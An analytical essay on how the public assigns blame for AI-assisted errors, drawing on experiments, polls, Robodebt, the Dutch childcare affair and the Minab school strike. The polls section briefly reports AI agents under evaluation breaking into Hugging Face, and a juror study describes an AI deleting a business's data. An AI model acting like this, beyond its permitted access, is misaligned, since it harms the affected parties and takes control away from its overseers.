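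People can also hold a machine partly responsible while still regarding it as a tool. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave spoken warnings or vibrated the steering wheel. The 746 participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and the assistant 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, they gave the driver and an active assistant about equal credit. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel made no difference.

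Another 194 people read about a crash in a car whose warning system was not described as AI. They did not hold this system more responsible when it was active; if anything, its rating fell slightly. The word "AI" therefore seems to be enough to make people treat a device as something that can be held responsible. It is less clear whether the word also excuses the driver. The driver's rating fell by an average of 17 points when the ordinary system was active, compared with 28 points when the AI was active. Longin and colleagues treat the 17-point drop as no effect because it was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two drops is not large, and they come from separate studies.

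In Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants saw more of a mind in an AI with a human biography than in a program with no name, and blamed it more for the same unfair decision. In one story, the AI that set the order of covid vaccinations for a university's medical workers was called Tay and described as a tall thirty-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog.

Joo also tested whether this could help a company avoid blame. In a final experiment, 101 people considered a case in which an AI for children's videos had shown violent clips to a three-year-old, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the company, the programmer and others. Giving the AI a mind lowered the company's share but not the programmer's. When an earlier group of 163 people rated each party separately, nobody else's blame fell significantly. The company's share may therefore have fallen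 because the shares had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI left less for the others. The effects were also small, and in the final experiment they were statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Even when the AI had a mind, people held the company more responsible than the AI.

Joo's result seems to conflict with the loan experiments, in which perceived mind did not explain the results, but the studies made different comparisons. Joo compared one AI with another, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human, who has both a mind and an official role. A firm that gives its chatbot a first name and hobbies may be blamed slightly less, but the public will probably still hold it responsible for the chatbot.

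### Where the machine's share goes

Software cannot pay compensation or be dismissed, so someone else eventually has to take on any blame people give it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this shift in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, which asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data. Participants divided fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that provided it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked all participants to divide the fault again.

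Three participants who judged the same case responded differently when the AI could no longer be blamed. All three had first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company that provided the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another divided it roughly in proportion to the other parties' existing shares, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company ended up with less fault than before.

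How common this is depends on how much of the AI's fault the company should have taken on. If it should have taken on all of it, as an employer generally pays for an employee's negligence at work, then 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI let some of that fault go to the user or the victim. If spreading the fault in proportion is acceptable, the figure is 27%. These percentages are rough because they come from fewer than 100 answers, but they show that some people distinguish between blaming the AI and blaming the company. One juror put 65% of the blame on the AI and did not want to blame the company separately "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it to.

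The same participants gave the AI some fault in nearly 40% of answers about cases where the company had also contributed to the harm, compared with roughly 10% to 16% for the other cases. Some of them may have blamed the AI as a stand-in for its provider. People who credited everyday AI systems with more planning or feeling were barely more likely to blame the AI in the case, so seeing machines as humanlike does not fully explain the blame.

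Adding parties to a case can change how much people blame the others, even when they rate each party separately. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests before releasing the AI, people blamed the user less but blamed the AI about as much as before. In another version, describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out, lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Dunn might likewise look less responsible if the benefits agency described its software as five modules from three suppliers. A complaint form that listed only "the officer" and "the system" might make him look more responsible.

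### The official who uses the system

An experiment in China comes closest to Kowal's case. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 people to imagine that they were due a welfare payment. Software from an outside company calculated the amount for their city's Social Security Bureau, and the Bureau's staff then confirmed it, which is more or less Dunn's job. The experiment varied the account giver, the party that would have to explain and face the consequences (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it). It also varied the account holder, the party entitled to question the account giver (a group of political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and rated how fair and acceptable the process was and how much they trusted it.

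Trust was highest when officials were to answer for the decision and lowest when the AI was. The researchers report each difference in trust as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. Trust was 0.146 higher for officials than for developers, and only 0.028 higher for humans in general than for the AI. Both differences are below 0.2, which by convention counts as small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who was told that officials would answer will be more trusting than one who was told that developers would about 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. For humans compared with the AI, the figure is 51 times in 100.

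The choice of account holder mattered about as much. People preferred a panel of citizens to one of experts (0.134) or political leaders (0.087), regardless of who had to give the account. The researchers had expected experts to do best, and they suggest that Chinese participants may think of experts as close to the government. Political leaders did about as well as citizens only when developers had to answer to them. A panel of citizens would still not give Kowal, the claimant, the chance to question the official directly.

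The researchers suggest that the effects may have been small because nothing went wrong in their story, and they expect people would care more after an actual error. That may be right, but they did not test it. The sample may also have exaggerated how much people notice. Of the 1,672 people recruited, 578 were excluded for failing an attention check that asked who gave the account and who held it, so those who remained had registered the difference. Everyone in the sample also reported a basic understanding of AI.

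The story in this experiment referred to officials only as a category of staff and named none of them, and the Bureau was not an option as the account giver. The result therefore supports a slight preference for hearing from the people who use the software over the people who wrote it. It does not show that people would rather hear from a named official such as Peter Dunn than from his agency.

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands with 2,483 people. Participants held a public body just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by its staff. Buying the algorithm from somebody else may slightly reduce how responsible people hold the body, because participants assigned it more responsibility when it had developed the algorithm in-house. This gives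 public bodies an incentive to buy software, although an agency that builds its own usually has a better chance of explaining and repairing it.

People also seem willing to act on these judgements. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), an American survey experiment on employment and unemployment decisions, found that respondents were slightly more likely to say they would take legal action when an algorithm had made the problematic decision than when a human had. They also judged identical decisions more harshly when they came from an algorithm, mainly because they thought algorithms made more errors and were less transparent. People who say they would sue may not do so, however, and a lawsuit usually needs a defendant other than the software.

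### Companies and their employees in the polls

When a poll offers a company as an answer, most people choose it. In August 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain who was most responsible for AI break-ins during testing. Of those polled, 56% chose the company, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems had been breached, while 14% did not know. People over 65 were more likely to blame individuals (21%, compared with 10% to 14% in younger groups), but they chose the company about as often as everyone else.

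When asked in the same poll what rules should prevent such incidents, about 64% of respondents wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Only 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry. These preferences concern paying for harm and preventing it, which an organisation can do better than an engineer.

California has taken a similar course over one of these incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November the state sued OpenAI, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The suit shows that a dispute over an AI system's conduct can go to court with an organisation as the defendant. It is not evidence of what the public wants, because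 a state has legal and financial reasons to sue a company.

An earlier YouGov poll covered more ordinary mistakes. After news that an airline's chatbot had promised a passenger a nonexistent discount, YouGov asked more than 18,000 people in 17 markets who was most to blame when a chatbot gives customers wrong information. Some 54% chose the company using the chatbot and 26% chose the chatbot's developer. Only 3% blamed the customer, and another 3% blamed nobody.

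YouGov also asked whether companies should be held responsible for errors by chatbots, websites and human customer-service staff. Across the 17 markets, similar shares said yes for each, with 71% for chatbots, 79% for websites and 76% for human staff. Most people therefore think the company should be responsible even when an employee made the error, although YouGov did not ask how much of the responsibility the employee should share.

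In Great Britain 81% held companies responsible for chatbot errors, compared with 57% in France, a gap of 24 points. The gap for websites was almost as large, at 21 points (88% against 67%). Most of the difference between the two countries therefore appears to reflect views of companies in general, or the way people answer such questions, rather than views of AI.

These findings count against the simple claim that people want a named individual to be responsible. When people could choose between a company and the individuals who work on its AI, four times as many chose the company as chose the individuals.

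However, neither poll tested the claim directly, so it needs to be narrowed rather than abandoned. "Individual researchers or engineers" are an unnamed group, and most people probably think of them as fairly junior. British respondents could not choose the chief executive or the manager who approved the test. Someone could also hold OpenAI responsible, want it to pay, and still expect a particular executive to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. The polls do not show how many people hold all three views.

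### A professional's decision or a company's product

In two surveys about medicine, by contrast, most respondents held the clinician responsible. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, a survey of 500 people, more than 80% said the mental health professional would be responsible if AI-assisted treatment led to an error such as a wrong diagnosis. Other options included the company that made the program, the clinic that bought it and the government agency that approved it. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey that let respondents choose several parties, 77.4% held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution.

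Patients in the focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* came even closer to asking for a named human. They wanted a clearly identifiable person to be accountable, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians agreed that they remained responsible but objected that they did not control how the systems worked. A few focus groups cannot show how common a view is, but they let participants use their own words, and these patients raised a point that no poll had offered them as an answer.

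Patients are less sure who is currently responsible. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of research on patients' worries, describes uncertainty about whether developers, hospitals or clinicians would be responsible when an AI system fails, which makes some patients uneasy about the technology. This is broadly consistent with the focus groups, since people can want a doctor to answer for a decision because they doubt that anyone will.

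Perhaps the setting explains the split. A patient deals with a professional who examines her and decides on her treatment, but nobody deals with an engineer at an AI company that way, so the company is the obvious party to turn to when its product goes wrong. The best support comes from the mental health survey, which also asked its 500 respondents who should ensure that the AI program is safe. This time the company that made the program came first, with 45.8%, followed by the mental health professional with 27% and the health system with 14.6%. They seem to have treated the decision about a patient as the professional's responsibility and the safety of the product mainly as the company's.

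The wording may have influenced these answers, though. The survey's first option was "the mental health professional who made the decision", which nearly states who was responsible. YouGov's British question likewise described the company as having "built and deployed" the system. In each case respondents chose the party whose role the question had just described, much as people in the hacking experiments blamed whoever had chosen to hack.

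Contact with the public is probably not the whole explanation either. Customer-service staff deal with clients constantly, yet most people hold the company responsible for an employee's errors, whether or not they also blame the employee. A doctor has more freedom to decide than these staff, has qualifications and professional duties of her own, and is usually known to her patients by name. Any of these differences could lead people to hold her responsible. The surveys cannot separate them because they covered real occupations, in which these features occur together.

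Dunn's name is on the letter, as a doctor's might be, but he has about as much freedom as a call-centre worker reading from a script. If people care most about discretion, they would mostly blame the agency for Kowal's underpayment, and blame Dunn only if he had a fair chance to notice the error, but they would blame Dunn if the visible name matters more to them. An experiment could settle this by keeping the mistake the same while varying how much freedom the official had and whether the letter named him. Participants would then choose whether to hold the official, his post, the agency or the software company responsible.

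## When the named person had little control over the decision

If people would blame Peter Dunn mainly because his name is on the letter, they might be treating him unfairly. Fair blame requires knowledge and control, and an officer who approves one AI output a minute may have neither. Even if Dunn had suspected the total on his screen was wrong, he might have had no way to change it.

This objection fails if his ignorance was his own fault. If the wage records were one click away and he had time to open them, he controlled whether anyone checked the payment, even though he did not control the software.

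### The moral crumple zone

Operators often have only partial control, and after an accident it can look greater than it was. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water to the steam generators. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve opened and jammed, and water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because a routine test two days earlier had left their valves closed, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water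 level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this account left out the designers of the control room and the managers, who had ignored problems with the blocked filters and ordered shortcuts in valve testing. A presidential commission described systemic problems, but it also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor.

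Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, delivered massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered nothing. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about these accidents nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. The technician also had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly just after a highly publicised accident.

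One example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but he or she did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

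Elish chose her cases to illustrate a mechanism, so they cannot show how common it is. The experiments with loan officers offer some independent support, because participants held a human more responsible when the human's partner was an AI.

### Why a person may miss the machine's errors

An operator with a real chance to intervene may still not take it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, by following a wrong recommendation or missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase this bias, while expecting to answer to other people reduces it. Some people show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

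Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half could consult unaltered advice from a chatbot, while the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

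Officials might also follow a machine selectively, accepting its advice when it matches a stereotype. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, calls this selective adherence and reports tests for it in the Netherlands. In the first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

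The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants also differ from the public in training and experience, which may help explain the result.

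These results are less reassuring about automation bias than they first appear, because the experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert, and people who deferred too much to both would appear unbiased. The participants also did not have a heavy caseload to clear under time pressure.

Giving people discretion can also let their own interests influence decisions. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys on staff appraisals. When managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's recommendations, their wish to protect working relationships brought back the bias the algorithm was supposed to remove.

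People do catch some errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff on an American child-welfare hotline whose software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike Dunn, who had nothing to compare his total with, these workers could compare the score with what the caller had told them.

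### How oversight can protect a faulty system

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone involved means well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, he argues, the vast majority of the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the protection against errors, bias and inflexibility that the policies require. Second, relying on that protection creates a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm that algorithms cause.

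Having Dunn click to approve each payment could make a faulty system easier to adopt without making it much safer. Suppose Kowal's agency had doubts about the software before buying it. With nobody to check the payments, the agency might have tested the software for longer or rejected it. With Dunn in place, managers could assure the minister that an officer approves every payment, and if a payment turned out to be wrong, the supplier could say that its product only made a recommendation.

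Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then examine the agency's justification. This would put the burden of justifying the algorithm on the people who choose the software.

The hotline study is a reason to doubt that oversight fails as generally as Green suggests. It does less to answer his second criticism, because a reviewer who catches many errors can still lend credibility to a system the agency should never have bought.

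### What meaningful control would require

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's criticism applies to control that exists only on paper. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners argued that having a person somewhere in the chain of decisions was not enough. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the phrase into two necessary conditions:

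- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation, who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven base this on "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, people control an action if it comes from their own capacity to respond to reasons, even if they could not have done anything else.

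Kowal's payment fails the tracking condition because the agency wants to pay claimants what the rules allow, but its software made a deduction for wages she never earned. Dunn cannot satisfy the tracing condition because he did not understand the calculation. The manager who approved the software might satisfy it if she knew how the software matched wage records. Meaningful human control therefore does not require the person nearest the decision to answer for it, and in this case it is a reason to name someone more senior.

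If an agency wants the operator to answer for a decision, the two conditions suggest checking that the operator has time, information, training and the authority to refuse. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which Elish also discusses, shows why authority alone is not enough. The plane's airspeed sensors froze over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

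| What the operator needs | What the pilots had |
|---|---|
| Time | Four minutes and 20 seconds between the sensors freezing and the crash. Recovery was still possible after the first minute. |
| Information | No reliable airspeed. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became too extreme for the computer to accept, and came back whenever a pilot corrected it. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. |
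| Authority to refuse | Full control, because the computer no longer overrode dangerous manoeuvres. |
| Training | Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots mainly monitor the automation. |

French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the cockpit's feedback and the crew's training, but American headlines were mostly about the pilots. The pilots had more than enough authority to save the plane, but they had poor information and little practice at flying it by hand.

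An officer's signature on a benefits letter shows at most that he had the authority to approve it. To test whether he can also catch mistakes, the agency could plant known errors in the files and count how many he finds at normal working speed. If he misses most of them, his approval is weak evidence that a payment is right, and the agency cannot fairly discipline him for missing another error.

### Robodebt

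Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, harmed hundreds of thousands of people using only data-matching and simple arithmetic. The government compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment. For example, someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing for the rest of the year would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight if the employer's record covered the full year. The system would then treat part of the benefits she was entitled to while out of work as a debt.

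Compliance officers used to examine the file and ask employers for information before deciding that anyone owed money. The new scheme was meant to remove most of that work. The Royal Commission into the scheme described the results in passages that Self Employed Australia collected in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. An early pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. In January 2017 a whistleblower at Centrelink, the benefits service, reported that the system sometimes counted income twice, as in Kowal's case, and that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that recipients had already supplied. The minister dictated a response within 15 minutes of hearing that a worker had spoken to a journalist, but it did not address the incorrect debts.

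The front-line staff therefore had little control, and some had tried to raise the alarm. Official inquiries looked for blame higher up. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the department that ran the scheme. The commissioner argued that the public needed to know its most powerful officials were accountable. He withheld the other names partly because people could lose their current jobs through publicity about breaches that would not have justified dismissal. He also thought the inquiry could deter misconduct even if those people were not named. Neither Campbell nor Leon could be punished, because both had left the public service.

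In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) named two more officials. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials during the preparation of a Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman (NACC, 2026). It cleared four others. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to the inquiry would be inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

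The Australian government paid for the damage from robodebt with public money. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that it had already refunded A$746 million when the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The judge criticised officials who had been "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

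Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reported that she called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing". The government had by then agreed to the new settlement, but she also wanted individuals to face consequences.

Robodebt also shows the risk of reading Green's argument as a case for removing people. The Royal Commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of automated decisions, and a body with the power to audit them. It also recommended that managers consult front-line staff when designing new programmes, which would give the people who first notice errors some influence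 over the system.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A similar disaster happened in the Netherlands, even though officials reviewed the software's selections. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of childcare benefit, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used risk-scoring software to choose applications for closer inspection. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the software treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Civil servants reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

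Those reviewers had authority but lacked the information to use it well. The software was only part of the problem. Parents lost their entire benefit over small errors because the tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Control was spread among the legislators who wrote the law, the ministers and managers who enforced it, and the judges who upheld it. In 2017 an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

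The people who answered publicly were mainly politicians. The junior minister responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee published the report *Unprecedented Injustice*. Rutte had not decided any parent's case, but he led the government that had let the policy continue. Resigning did little harm to his career, since he won the election two months later and stayed in office.

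As in Australia, the state paid. It offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each, and the data-protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. With the fine, the regulator formally found the tax authority at fault, but the money only moved from one part of the state to another.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Much less is settled about the American strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

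The fullest account of the causes comes from Bloomberg, whose sources were officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account, which lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The article's headline, from a partisan newsletter, overstates the evidence, since AI was one cause among several and the Pentagon had published no findings. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting system, recommended the school site as a target.

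Palantir, which supplies Maven, denies that its software was to blame and says there is no evidence that it was, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). In October the retired American general David Petraeus also said he believed a human had made the final call.

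Even if Petraeus is right, that human may have had little control. Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of less than 90 seconds per target. Several teams were probably working at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But it does make it urgent to use the checklist to establish whether the officer could see how old the images were, had time to ask for newer ones, and could delay the strike without a penalty.

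The Pentagon could answer these questions but has been slow to do so. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released them, according to Newsweek.

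Without the findings, the public has no official account of who approved the target or what that person knew. The children and their families have suffered the consequences. Naming the officer who gave final approval would let the families know whom to question, but it might also create another moral crumple zone. If nothing on the officer's screen showed that the building was a school, the families would have more reason to question whoever left the old intelligence in the system or cut the staff who might have corrected it.

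## How much people will give up to have a human responsible

An officer who has the time and information to catch a machine's errors costs more than one who clicks through sixty files in a morning, and claimants may wait longer for their money. People who tell a pollster that a human should be responsible rarely have to consider the expense or the delay. In a conjoint experiment, they have to weigh such drawbacks because they choose between whole systems, and the one with the responsible human may also be slower, more expensive or less accurate.

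### How choices become percentages

Suppose Anna Kowal's benefits agency asks claimants to choose between pairs of systems that differ in two features: who is responsible for the payment (an officer or the software) and how many payments the software gets right (97% or 95%). A statistical model uses many such choices to estimate a preference score for each version of a feature, which researchers call a level. People choose systems with a higher-scoring level more often. The scores within a feature add up to zero, so the gap between them is what matters.

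If "officer responsible" scores 2 and "software responsible" scores −2, the range for responsibility is 4 points. If 97% accuracy scores 0.5 and 95% scores −0.5, the range for accuracy is 1 point. A feature's relative importance is its range divided by the sum of all the ranges, so responsibility's is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, and accuracy's is 20%.

Now suppose the agency adds a third kind of software, which gets only 60% of payments right, and claimants score it 6 points below the 97% version. The range for accuracy rises from 1 to 6, and the share for responsibility falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 40%, even though claimants want a responsible officer as much as before. So a percentage of this kind means little without the list of levels used to calculate it, and two studies are comparable only if they offered people similar choices.

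### A responsible doctor in Denmark and Singapore

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,027 Danish adults chose between AI systems for hospitals. In each of 12 rounds, they picked one of three systems or rejected them all. The systems varied in six features, drawn from earlier studies and two focus groups. The table gives the scores for the most and least popular level of each feature, and the feature's relative importance, calculated from the range of its scores.

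| Feature | Most popular level | Least popular level | Range | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Physician responsible: 1.900 | AI system responsible: −1.900 | 3.800 | 48% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision: 1.106 | No explanation: −0.836 | 1.942 | 25% |
| Discrimination | System tested for bias: 0.602 | Not tested: −0.602 | 1.204 | 15% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician: 0.267 | As good as a physician: −0.319 | 0.586 | 7% |
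| Type of decision | Diagnosis: 0.123 | Treatment planning: −0.123 | 0.246 | 3% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe disease only: 0.060 | Severe disease too: −0.060 | 0.120 | 2% |

The published percentages differ slightly, at 46.8% for responsibility and 27.3% for explanation. They match a calculation that uses each feature's highest score instead of its range. The order of the features is the same either way.

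Among Danes, making the AI system responsible instead of the physician lowered the score by 3.8 points, while moving all five other features from their worst to their best level raised it by 4.1 in total. On average, then, a system that was itself responsible needed the best level of every other feature to score slightly higher than one with a responsible physician and the worst level of every other feature.

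That is a great deal to give up, but the only alternative to a responsible physician was a responsible AI system. People could not choose the hospital, the developer or the health service. Some may have picked the physician only because the other option left nobody to answer for the decision. Most people in YouGov's polls held a company responsible when it was on the list, so many of those who chose the physician might have chosen a hospital if they could.

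The AI in this experiment was also never worse than a physician. Ploug and colleagues left out worse systems because they did not expect hospitals to adopt them, and they acknowledge that including them would probably have changed the weight of performance. The 7% for performance therefore means that Danes saw little need for AI that outperforms their doctor, but the experiment did not test whether they would accept AI that makes more mistakes.

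Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) have since repeated an adapted version of the experiment with 596 members of an online panel in Singapore, reported in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Responsibility again had the highest relative importance (31.5%), followed by explainability (27.7%) and testing for discrimination (15.9%). The AI system was again the only alternative to the doctor, and its quality was never lower than a doctor's.

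These three features rank in the same order as in Denmark, but responsibility leads explanation by only 4 points, compared with about 20 in Denmark. The difference may partly reflect wording rather than culture. The Danish feature concerned responsibility "for the final decision", which could mean either making the decision or answering for it. The Singaporean feature was defined as who ultimately bears responsibility for the AI's suggestions, which is closer to answering for them.

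Some of the gap may come from how each study calculated its percentages. The relative importance of the severity of the illness was about 11% in Singapore and less than 2% in Denmark. Suppose one person wants hospitals to use AI only for minor illnesses, and another wants equally strongly for them to use it for severe ones too. Their scores average to zero, so severity appears not to matter, although both people cared about it. The Danish percentages come from scores averaged over everyone. Toh and colleagues report how the Singapore percentages varied with a person's age and education, so they probably calculated them for each person before averaging, which prevents opposing preferences from cancelling out.

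The Danish method therefore gives more weight to features on which nearly everyone agrees, and having a doctor responsible is likely to be one of them. A fair comparison would require recalculating the Danish results person by person. Until then, the drop from 46.8% to 31.5% is poor evidence that Singaporeans care less than Danes about having a doctor responsible.

Toh and colleagues also conclude that their respondents preferred an explainable AI to a responsible doctor, because explainability "like a doctor's" had the highest score of any single level. This doesn't follow, because a feature can have the highest single score and still make less difference to people's choices. Responsibility had two levels, so its top score is always half of its range, while explainability had three, so its top score can be as much as two thirds of its range.

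### When the machine may be worse than a doctor

An American experiment filled one of the gaps in the Danish design. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth photographs the rash and an AI makes the first diagnosis. Participants chose between pairs of visits that differed in, among other things, whether a clinician was present and how well the AI performed, from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist.

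A clinician's presence raised the probability of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner raised it by 19.1 points, and one better than a specialist raised it by 32.5. The AI's performance therefore affected choices more than a clinician's presence did, which seems to contradict the Danish results.

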